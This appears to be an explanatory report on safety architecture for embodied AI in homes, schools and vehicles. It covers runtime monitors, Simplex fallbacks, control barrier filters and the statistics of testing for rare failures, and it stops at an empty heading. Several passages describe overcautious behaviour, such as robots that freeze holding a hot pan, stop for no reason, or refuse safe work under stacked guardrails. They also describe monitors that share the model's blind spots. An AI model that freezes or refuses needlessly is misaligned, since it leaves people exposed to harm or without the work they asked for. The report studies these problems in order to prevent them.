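# Safety architecture for embodied AI in homes, schools and vehicles

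## What a body changes, and what safety architecture means

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a device such as a car, a robot or a toy. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, call the label partly a marketing term that sets recent systems apart from traditional robotics, where researchers have worked on safety for decades. The recent systems differ in their software. Traditional industrial robots repeated programmed movements behind a fence. Many newer devices run on foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, so their movements depend on how the model interprets the scene.

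These models make mistakes, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on model capability and safety architecture. Model capability is how well the model perceives, predicts, plans and carries out tasks. Safety architecture is everything around the model that keeps its errors from causing harm: physical limits, checks on commands, monitoring, fallback behaviour and human support. Each of these parts is a safeguard. Developers disagree about how much capability and architecture each contribute to safety.

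### Three devices

The driverless taxi is the most mature example. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026 its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles a week. Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Home humanoid robots are much newer. NEO, from the American company 1X, is 5'6" tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), and 1X's *NEO* lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. 1X wants it to tidy, fetch things and fold laundry. 1X (2026) announced full-scale production in April 2026 and planned the first customer deliveries for the same year.

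The third device is a talking toy, a plush animal that has a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model but hardly moves. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for this field, count a device as "physical AI" only if it has an actuator, a part that moves something, so a toy that merely speaks is a borderline case. It belongs with the other two devices because a child encounters it as an object in the room. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new non-profit institute, raises the concern, as a forecast rather than a measured result, that people may trust and depend on an AI more readily when it has a body, and that children are especially prone to unhealthy attachment.

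### One command, from sensor to motor

Suppose somebody asks a home robot to move a hot pan from the stove to the counter. The robot uses its microphones and cameras to take in the request and work out where the pan, the counter and the people are. It then forms a plan and turns the plan into commands for its motors. Some robots use separate models for these steps, while a vision-language-action model combines them by turning camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

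Safeguards can sit at every point along this path, and even before the robot moves, its maker can rule out a task. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that 1X blocks cooking entirely on the first NEOs, so a real one might never touch the pan. Engineers call the places and conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, which for a taxi might mean certain streets, speeds and weather.

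If the robot accepts the task, the next safeguards act on the model's output. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one arrangement in detail. A runtime monitor tracks perception, plans and commands while the robot works and detects when something is going wrong. It uses its own channels, which may include extra sensors. A "decision gate" then screens the plan and can reject it, trigger a new one or put a question to the user. The gate mainly handles semantic hazards, which are dangers that depend on what things mean in context, such as when a robot is about to set a soft toy down on a hot stove.

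An approved plan can still go wrong during execution if the arm drifts or somebody walks in. A second gate, called a safety filter, therefore checks each command just before it reaches the motors. It blocks unsafe commands or changes them, for instance by slowing the arm or bending its path away from a person. (The next section gives the mathematics.) Kim and colleagues insist that no command may bypass this filter.

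The physical limits come after the filter and work even if all the software has failed. NEO has a soft outer body, covered joints that cannot pinch a finger, and low-inertia drives.

A fallback and human support supplement this path. The fallback is what the device does when it cannot safely continue its task. A driverless vehicle's fallback must bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable, low-risk state such as a stop out of traffic. Human support can be remote assistance, in which a distant person answers the device's questions without steering it, or teleoperation, in which a distant person moves the device directly. Waymo uses remote assistance. Its staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents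 can move a stopped car. About 70 people are on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 cars, which is too few to watch every car as it drives.

1X uses the second. When an owner books a session, an employee wearing a VR headset guides NEO through a chore it has not learned. Teleoperation therefore makes up for missing capability at least as much as it guards against errors, and we could learn little about the robot's model from a low accident rate.

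The taxi has the same layout with different parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, geometry alone would let the taxi pass, but the slower model can signal it to turn round. A decoder combines their outputs and proposes a path. A separate validation layer, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a "hard backstop", then checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws.

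Waymo describes its validation layer as itself AI-based, and the decoder that proposes the paths also produces signals for validating them. A single fault could therefore disable several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own design, because a checker that is also a foundation model may share training data with the model it checks, and so make the same mistakes. David Reichwein, an engineer who runs a consultancy, insists in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (2026) that "the layer that refuses must not interpret" and should use only fixed limits and fixed geometry, with no inference. But such a layer cannot recognise the soft toy on the stove, so another component has to interpret the scene, and it can be wrong.

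The parts also affect one another. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) divides an embodied system into four layers (physical interaction, system software, algorithms and decisions, and cloud and data) and traces how a fault or an attack in one layer spreads to the others until it causes physical harm. Another survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), covers more than 500 works and treats safety as a property of the whole loop of perceiving, thinking and acting, but also calls for safety inside the model itself.

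### Hazard, severity, exposure and the levels of driving

Safety engineers divide danger into hazard, severity and exposure. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a hot pan. Severity is how bad the injury would be, and exposure is how often and for how long people are within reach of the hazard. A hot pan over a crawling child is the same hazard, with the same severity, as one over an empty kitchen floor, but the exposure is very different. Car engineers also rate controllability, the chance that a driver can still avert the harm. In a driverless taxi, the safety architecture has to do this instead.

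The level of driving automation determines who is responsible for driving. The engineering body SAE International defines levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but a human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 it drives within its operational design domain and reaches a minimal risk condition without any human. Level 5 would have no such limits. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. A higher level does not mean a safer car, since a mediocre Level 2 system with an alert driver may crash less than an immature Level 4 system. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance at seven operators, argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs far more rigorous remote support than one with a human backup.

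### How a body changes the risk

When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person usually has to act on it before anyone is hurt. A robot can cause harm without that step, and a corrected response can't undo it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the best models still hallucinate and that nobody can hit refresh on the road. Alt and colleagues add that harm can be delayed, as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler. A rule about collision force would allow the handover because nothing collides.

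Software developers are used to treating refusal or inaction as the safe default, but that default can fail when the software controls a body. Kim and colleagues return to the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child enters the kitchen and walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and freeze the robot, leaving the pan within the child's reach. In their alternative, the monitor passes on the danger as a keep-out zone around the child, one metre wide for a hot object and 0.3 metres when the only risk is a collision. The robot then slows down and sets the pan on a surface farther away. This is a worked example in a position paper, which does not demonstrate it on a robot. The same reasoning applies to a taxi that brakes to a halt in a live lane. It also explains why a false stop, in which a safeguard intervenes when nothing was wrong,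 can be dangerous as well as inconvenient.

Whether an instruction to a robot is dangerous depends on the scene. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Context matters for chatbots too, since many questions are harmless from one person and worrying from another. Barez therefore overstates the difference when he calls chatbot safety absolute on the grounds that no one should get a bomb recipe. A firmer distinction is that a chatbot receives most of its context as text, while a robot has to extract it from camera images of a room it may never have seen. An instruction that passed every test in the laboratory kitchen can be dangerous in the next house.

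Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to use it, but embodied AI also affects people who made no such choice and whom a warning in the user manual does not reach. Examples include a cyclist beside a driverless taxi, a visitor to a house with a humanoid robot, and a pupil whose school has installed a camera system.

Sensors create a separate problem because they move with the device. A home robot carries a camera and microphone from room to room and stores the floor plan. During a booked support session for NEO, a 1X employee can see and hear the home, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it.

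The last change is that many machines run the same software. Cars in a fleet share one model, so a rare scene that makes one fail will make any other that meets it fail too. 1X says its factory can build 10,000 NEOs a year, and a flaw in a software update could reach all of them on the same day. A fix could reach them just as fast, which is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn one by one. Switching off a fleet is harder than updating it. Alt and colleagues note that it may take physical visits to many homes, and that a permanent connection for remote control brings its own security and privacy risks.

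A single device's failure is usually local and bounded. A robot that drops a pan can hurt people in the kitchen, but it cannot copy itself into other kitchens as malicious code can. Designers can limit its strength, reach and battery capacity, and bystanders can often see it fail. The harm from one event is therefore limited, though it can include a death. Total harm rises with the number of devices and how closely their failures coincide.

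### How much energy, and who is watching

Part of that ceiling follows from school physics. A moving body carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times its speed squared. For a 30 kg robot walking at 1.4 metres per second:

½ × 30 × 1.4² ≈ 29 joules

For a 2,200 kg car at 17 mph, which is 7.6 metres per second:

½ × 2,200 × 7.6² ≈ 64,000 joules, or 64 kJ

The car carries about 2,200 times as much kinetic energy at a speed most drivers would call slow, and doubling its speed would quadruple that energy. A light robot can be designed so that a bump does little damage, but no soft cover would make a collision with the car harmless, so the car's safety depends on not hitting anyone.

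At the top running speed that 1X lists, 6.2 metres per second, the same robot carries about 580 joules, far more than at walking pace. If it falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases roughly 200 joules. In a home, though, the worst hazard may be whatever the robot is holding. A litre of boiling water gives off about 260 kJ as it cools to body temperature, four times the car's kinetic energy. Only a small part of that heat would reach anyone's skin, but it would be enough to scald.

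| | Homes | Schools | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Residents, visitors, small children, pets | Pupils and staff, who cannot easily leave | Passengers, other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Who supervises | The owner, often in another room; a remote operator in booked sessions | Teachers with a class to run; staff who review alarms | At Level 2 the driver; at Level 4 nobody in the car, with remote staff on call |
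| Energy the machine carries | About 29 J for a walking 30 kg humanoid, plus the heat or sharpness of its load; almost none in a toy | Almost none in a camera, little in a small classroom robot; a false alarm can bring armed police | About 64 kJ for a 2,200 kg car at 17 mph |
| What a safe stop looks like | Put the load down out of reach, then stand still; for a toy, end the conversation and involve an adult | For a robot, stand still; for a camera, have a person check before the alarm goes out, quickly enough to matter if the weapon is real | Leave the traffic lane, then halt |

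Alt and colleagues also note that safety for cars centres on avoiding contact, while almost every household task requires it. A car's safety filter has the clear goal of keeping the car away from everything. A robot that helps somebody out of a chair must touch them with the right force, and its filter has to distinguish that touch from a dangerous one.

### Two positions

Reichwein writes that engineers in nuclear, aerospace and heavy industry judge a machine by how it behaves once something has gone wrong, and that a high success rate does not get it approved. In his example, a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand can ship, but one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and occasionally does something irreparable cannot. He adds that approval applies to a particular machine. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls several different bodies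 with one model, and each new hand brings new forces and new places to trap a finger. Reichwein sells advice in this area and lists nine provisional patents, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. Barez reaches a similar view from academic research. He wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", including an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

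The other position is that better models prevent most of the situations in which safeguards are needed. Fewer people advocate it outright. In driving, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI software at Tesla, comes closest. Defending cars that rely mainly on cameras, he said, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," New India Abroad reported. He did not say that safeguards are unnecessary, but Tesla's method follows the same reasoning. A single "end-to-end" network turns raw video into driving commands, and Elluswamy holds that it can learn subtle value judgements, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. For homes, 1X's founder Bernt Børnich told an NVIDIA podcast that robots must live and learn among people to become careful around a pet, though his own robot also has a soft body and pinch-proof joints.

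One good argument for this second view is that a safety filter acts late, when few options remain. A driver who notices the child behind the parked van slows down early and never needs the emergency brake. Checks that do not understand the scene also miss many semantic hazards, so better safeguards may require more capable models. Reichwein's rule is also incomplete, since how often a machine fails still matters when its fallback carries risk. A taxi that makes a safety stop every ten minutes endangers traffic far more than one that does so once a year, even though both have the same fallback.

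Waymo's approach falls between the two. It has moved to fewer and larger models but still calls the independent validation layer non-negotiable. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale, but Waymo has not published the comparison behind that statement. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour the firm with the longest head start.

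A rough product shows what is in dispute:

expected harm = exposure × model error rate × share of errors that get past the safeguards × severity

Better models lower the error rate, safeguards lower the share of errors that get through, and physical limits lower the severity of the harm. If these factors were independent, a tenfold improvement in any of them would reduce expected harm equally, and the choice between them would come down to cost. But they may not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes one error in 1,000 tasks and the safeguards miss one error in 100, which gives one harmful event in 100,000 tasks. A new model that makes a tenth as many errors would lower this to one in a million if the safeguards still missed the same share. If the remaining errors occur in unusual scenes where the safeguards are also weak, however, the safeguards might miss one in ten,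 and the rate would still be one in 100,000.

Comparing the effects of the safeguards and the model requires experiments that change each while holding the other fixed, then compare the harm. Companies rarely provide such a test publicly, because a software release can change both at once. The experiments should count harm to people, including harm caused by the safeguards' interventions. A count of collisions alone would miss the danger from a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan beside a child.

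## How a simple checker and a safe fallback can contain an unreliable model

Control engineers can study safeguards without any crash data. They assume that the model may issue any command, however bad, and try to prove that the rest of the system still keeps the machine safe. If the proof succeeds, safety depends on the proof's assumptions rather than the model's capability. An aircraft meets these assumptions far more easily than a robot in a kitchen.

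### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a design of this kind. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarizes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a second program is fast but too complicated to verify. The designer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then quickly checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The fast program affects only how long the user waits, and the final list is always correct, even if a human does the sorting in place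 of the fast program.

A moving machine is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha therefore asks a weaker question: if the machine carried out the command, could a simple controller still recover from the result? In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, a simple, verified controller stands by, and a verified decision module chooses between them. In every control cycle:

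1. The sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The complex controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
4. If the simple controller could keep the machine safe from that state onwards, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the machine is well inside the safe region again, the decision module can hand control back.

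The decision module has to predict whether the machine can still avoid harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A robot that is 10 cm from a person and moving towards them at 1 m/s has not hit anyone, but it needs 25 cm to stop if its brakes slow it by 2 m/s². *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such a state admissible but not recoverable. The module must switch to the fallback before the machine leaves the recoverable states. A common method is to shrink the region of recoverable states by the furthest the state could move in one cycle, so that the module switches in time.

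Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. *S3A* (2012) lists other uses, including pacemakers and a fleet of remote-controlled cars, and notes that engineers can upgrade the complex controller safely. That would suit home robots, whose makers expect to keep replacing the model.

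The proof covers only faults in the complex controller. Sha requires that these faults cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design gives no protection if both controllers share a computer and its operating system crashes, since the decision module may stop too. One remedy, described in *S3A*, is to run the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip.

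Designers also have to decide how early to switch. Switching early uses the simple controller so often that the machine loses most of the benefit of the complex one, while switching late leaves little room for error. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies this balance as one of two main difficulties. The other is the sudden change of control, which the paper's method is meant to soften by mixing the two controllers' outputs.

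### Runtime assurance and safety filters

Runtime assurance is the broader name for protecting a running system with a monitor and a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs in which the main controller may be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot. One school of thought focuses most verification on the monitor, the backup and the switching logic, because nobody can verify an advanced controller to current certification standards.

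Simplex replaces the whole command when it intervenes, whereas the safety filter from the previous section usually keeps most of the command and changes only what safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures the remaining safety margin. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the theory.

The designer first picks a function h of the machine's state x that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state where the function is not negative:

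safe set = all x with h(x) ≥ 0

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, the safety margin is h = d − 0.2, so at 1.0 m the margin is 0.8 m.

The filter has to guarantee that a robot which starts in the safe set never leaves it. Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that it is enough to stop h from falling when the machine is exactly on the boundary. The modern condition applies everywhere in the set, so the machine slows down before it gets there:

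rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero.) The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. Because the person is standing still, the margin shrinks at the robot's approach speed v, so the condition becomes:

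v ≤ α × (d − 0.2)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s from 1.0 m away, at up to 0.4 m/s from 0.6 m, and not at all from 0.2 m.

The filter then looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the model's command:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖², subject to the condition above

If the model commands 0.5 m/s towards the person, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the model commands 1.2 m/s towards the person and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.8 m/s and leaves the sideways speed, because sideways motion does not use up the margin. With one condition and no motor limits, a formula gives the filtered command directly. A bump or a small measurement error may put the robot inside the margin, for example by 0.1 m. The same condition then requires the robot to back away at 0.1 m/s or more, so the filter drives it back towards the safe set.

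The value of α determines how cautious the filter is. A low value makes it step in early and gently, while a high value leaves the model unrestricted until late. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the corresponding parameter as one the designer can tune. The robot's brakes limit how high α can be set. With α = 2 the robot could approach at 1.6 m/s from 1.0 m away, but it would then have to slow at 3.2 m/s² to stay within the limit, and a robot that can only manage 2 m/s² would break it. The formal definition rules this out by requiring that, in every state, at least one command the machine can carry out satisfies the condition (*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, 2026).

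Finding a function that passes this test is easy for a point moving along a line but generally difficult for a real machine, as *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters* acknowledges. Filters can also chatter, meaning their corrections switch rapidly back and forth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex on small processors. It adds that designs that blend two controllers are hard to certify, and that computing the states a machine could reach takes a lot of processing power.

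All these methods prevent harm, but they don't ensure that the robot finishes its task. If the model controlling a coffee-delivery robot keeps steering it toward people, a good filter will stop the robot every time, and the coffee won't be delivered.

### What a slow monitor costs

The speed limits above ignore the delay between a change in the scene and a change in the robot's motion. Suppose the robot is again 1.0 m from a person, must keep 0.2 m clear, and brakes at a = 2 m/s² after a reaction delay t. It travels vt before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while they do, so it can stop in time only if:

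vt + v²/(2a) ≤ 0.8 m

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 1.6a)

| Reaction delay | Highest safe speed, person standing still | Highest safe speed, person approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.6 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.05 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.68 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

A monitor that takes a second to respond therefore costs the robot more than half its speed, even though the brakes and the model are the same. Better brakes hardly help. Doubling them to 4 m/s² raises the limit from 0.68 to only 0.73 m/s when the delay is one second, though it raises it from 1.6 to about 2.2 m/s when the delay is a tenth of a second. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.8 m/s or faster, a one-second delay leaves no safe speed at all. (The right-hand column counts the person's movement until the robot has stopped.)

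Large models are slow compared with motor controllers, so several designers separate the two. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Takeshi Ando of Panasonic's research centre in Singapore proposes that a vision-language-action model should send the robot proposals that other software can reject, rather than commands. Planning that can tolerate delay would run on remote servers, while the robot's own controllers would keep the final authority to stop. Each proposal would include speed and force limits, a fallback and an expiry time, for example 500 milliseconds, so that the robot does not act on outdated information about the room. Even 500 milliseconds is a long time near people, since someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in that time.

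### The case for separate guardrails

Kim and colleagues, whose design the previous section described from sensor to motor, argue that robots run by foundation models need this separation. They group the plan gate and the safety filter into an intervention layer, which acts on warnings from a separate monitoring layer. They make their case by ruling out simpler arrangements.

Safety training, a safety filter and a plan checker each leave hazards uncovered when used alone. Training improves the model's typical behaviour, the researchers say, but when the model misjudges an unfamiliar room, nothing prevents the motors from carrying out its decision. Real-world training data also contain few catastrophes to learn from. A safety filter alone would let through semantic hazards such as the knife handover in the previous section. A checker that only reads plans could reject the handover, but it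 could not respond if the arm slipped while carrying out an approved plan.

They conclude that a robot needs all of these layers and that the layers should be separate from the model. The guardrail should not share the model's parameters or training objectives, and should share as little training data as possible, so that an auditor can test it independently. The guardrail's parts should also be separate from each other, so that engineers can replace one without retraining the rest.

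The argument shows that each simpler arrangement leaves a gap, but not that the layered design closes all of them, because it rests on worked examples rather than tests. Some machines don't need the full design. A slow, light robot vacuum may be safe enough through its physical limits alone. Extra layers can also make a robot too cautious. If each layer applies its own strictest rule, the robot rejects good plans and stops for no reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that the plan checker should approve a risky plan on condition that the filter can maintain the required distance, and should step in only when the filter signals that it cannot.

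Other researchers divide responsibility for safety more evenly between the model and its safeguards. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a proposal that combines written rules for the model, checks at several stages and training data about safety. "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end," says Hamed Hassani, one of the researchers. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) also covers safety at every stage, from collecting training data to using guardrails during operation.

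Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, want to apply the idea to chatbots. They argue that most chatbot safeguards judge one answer at a time, while harm in teaching or therapy often builds up over many turns. A support chatbot might follow its instructions about self-harm when the risk is obvious but miss the risk when the signs accumulate slowly. The paper therefore treats a conversation like a robot's path, which has to stay inside a permitted region throughout.

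In their system, the Grounded Observer, one model drafts a reply and a second model compares it with a set of external rules. The observer can block the draft, have the first model write another, or steer the conversation elsewhere, and developers can change the rules without retraining either model. The researchers have used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in public schools. They do not claim an absolute formal guarantee, because the system can only estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to define exactly. A filter can calculate how quickly the robot's margin in metres is shrinking in the example above, but nobody has an equivalent measure for a conversation that is drifting towards bad medical advice.

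### Hazards and sensors

A barrier function protects against any unsafe command the model might issue, but only if the designer has described the hazard. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm stays well away from the pitcher, so a filter that checks clearance approves every movement, and the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor. An engineer who had thought of the cord could have written a limit for it, but homes contain too many such arrangements to list in advance.

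Many safety requirements are also hard to express in physical terms. Tsai and colleagues note that keeping somebody safe can depend on a combination of distance, force, temperature and the object the robot is carrying. They cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot whose system inferred safety rules from camera images. The remaining failures occurred because the system misread the situation or drew the boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. In an unfamiliar room, the filter therefore depends on a capable model to determine what it should enforce.

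The sensors must also be accurate. A hot glass and a cold one can look identical to a camera, and a robot without a temperature sensor could hand over either. Errors in distance matter even when the robot has identified every object correctly. Suppose the camera in the earlier example overestimates the distance by 0.3 m. The filter would try to stop the robot at a measured distance of 0.2 m, which is past the point of contact, so the robot would touch the person while still moving at 0.1 m/s. The person might barely notice a light robot at that speed, but could be hurt if it was holding a knife. Random disturbances are less serious because the filter corrects them in later cycles, but it cannot correct a constant error that its sensors do not reveal.

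### The full mug

Both Simplex and safety filters also need a safe fallback, and for many robots that fallback is to stop. Stopping can be dangerous, because some legged robots fall when their power is cut and a car can halt in moving traffic. A fallback that works on one trip can also fail on the next. For example, a sudden stop may be safe when a robot is carrying nothing but spill coffee when it is carrying a full mug.

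When a robot brakes, the liquid it is carrying keeps moving and its surface tilts. At a steady deceleration a, the tangent of the tilt angle is a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface by about 12°, which raises the coffee by 0.8 cm at the edge of a mug with a radius of 4 cm. If the robot brakes suddenly, the coffee can rise to about twice that height. A mug filled to 1 cm below the rim would then spill forward, towards the person the robot was braking to avoid.

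Gentler braking at 0.5 m/s² would raise the coffee by no more than about 0.4 cm. But the stopping rule would then allow only 0.85 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m, compared with 1.6 m/s for a robot with an empty mug. If the filter still assumes the stronger brakes, the robot may be moving at 1.6 m/s at that distance. Hard braking would spill the coffee, and gentle braking would need 2.7 m and hit the person. The robot would have no safe option, even though every command up to that moment had passed the check.

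Hynninen and Kyrki's *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (2026) describes a better emergency stop for robots carrying liquid. The controller models the liquid as a pendulum and repeatedly calculates the quickest stop that keeps its tilt below a limit, which depends on the gap between the liquid and the rim. Hynninen and Kyrki tested it in simulation and on a Franka robot arm carrying water. In one trajectory that Tsai and colleagues cite, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds when the controller did not account for the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3°.

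The longer stop took only 0.14 seconds more. However, the arm was fixed in place, and the method needs the size of the container and the level of the liquid, which a home robot would have to work out itself. The method also heavily penalizes spilling and allows a slower stop, whereas Tsai and colleagues would have the robot prioritize avoiding the person over limiting the spill. The right order probably depends on whether the mug contains water or boiling tea, so the fallback needs to rank harms as well as avoid them.

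### Changing the limits while the robot works

Supporters of filters reply that the limits need not be fixed. In the hot-pan example from the previous section, the monitor widens the zone around a child because the pan is hot. Tsai and colleagues also describe a filter that restricted a robot arm differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge, and that stopped it from putting a metal cup in a microwave. The same approach could handle the mug if a model recognised that it was full and lowered the braking figure in the stopping rule before the robot set off.

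An update to the safety zone can arrive too late, though. Suppose a robot is 0.8 m from a child when the monitor detects that the pan it is carrying is hot and widens the zone from 0.3 m to 1.0 m. The margin drops from 0.5 m to −0.2 m. The guarantee only covers a robot that starts inside the safe set, and this robot is now outside it without having moved. With α = 1 the condition requires it to retreat at 0.2 m/s, which a robot moving forwards cannot do at once. Kim and colleagues suggest that the filter should apply cautious limits while the slower model finishes its reasoning. This is safer, but it slows the robot on every trip, though the model finds a hazard on only a few. Some recent work instead uses a model to predict hazards and check that a backup manoeuvre is still possible, which again makes the safeguard depend on the model's capability.

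The model that sets the limits can also be wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that moves the robot. An engineer can contain the damage by letting its updates tighten a fixed set of limits but never loosen them. The worst result of a bad update would then be a false stop or a missed hazard that the fixed limits never covered.

Nobody has settled when the robot may lift a restriction. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a cloth and starts rinsing it, but somebody interrupts. Later, a different person asks the robot to wipe a pale chair. The task record may list the cloth as clean even though the rinse never finished. Tsai and colleagues propose that a restriction should stay in force until the robot has evidence about that particular cloth or an authorised person lifts it, and that a guest's request should not count as authorisation to change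 the homeowner's rules. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often such a robot would refuse safe work.

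## What testing can show about rare failures, and what independent layers add

Where no proof covers a hazard, a manufacturer has to rely on testing. Suppose a home robot completes 500 chores in a trial without hurting anyone. A robot that injures somebody once in every 200 chores on average would still have about an 8% chance of getting through the same trial. In a household that gave it 20 chores a day, that robot would injure someone every ten days on average.

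### The rule of three

Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Statisticians usually call a rate implausible if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one that satisfies:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

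A tester who sees no failures in n hours can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, a result known as the rule of three.

To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company needs three million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots working four hours a day would take 750 days to log them. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly 1,200 days. Even robots ten times safer than the target would have a 26% chance of failing the test by having at least one dangerous failure in the three million hours.

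A target of one in a million is typical of industrial safety. Engineers sort safety functions, such as the circuit that cuts a robot's motors when somebody opens a gate, into bands by how often they fail dangerously. The bands are called safety integrity levels (SIL) in one standard and performance levels (PL) in another. SIL 2 and PL d both require a rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours.

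| Band | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed to show the upper limit | Time for 1,000 robots at four hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 (PL b or c) | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 75 days |
| SIL 2 (PL d) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 750 days |
| SIL 3 (PL e) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 21 years |

Engineers seldom run tests long enough to measure the rate of rare failures. For hardware such as relays, they combine the known failure rates of the components, and for software they follow prescribed methods of development and checking. A large neural network has no component failure rates and no specification precise enough to check it against, so its developers depend more on testing than relay makers do.

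Strictly, the count also starts again whenever the software changes. If a company updates its 1,000 robots every month, they log only 120,000 hours between updates. A month without failures then shows only that the failure rate is below one in 40,000 hours, which is 25 times the target rate.

### Why nobody can drive their way to safety

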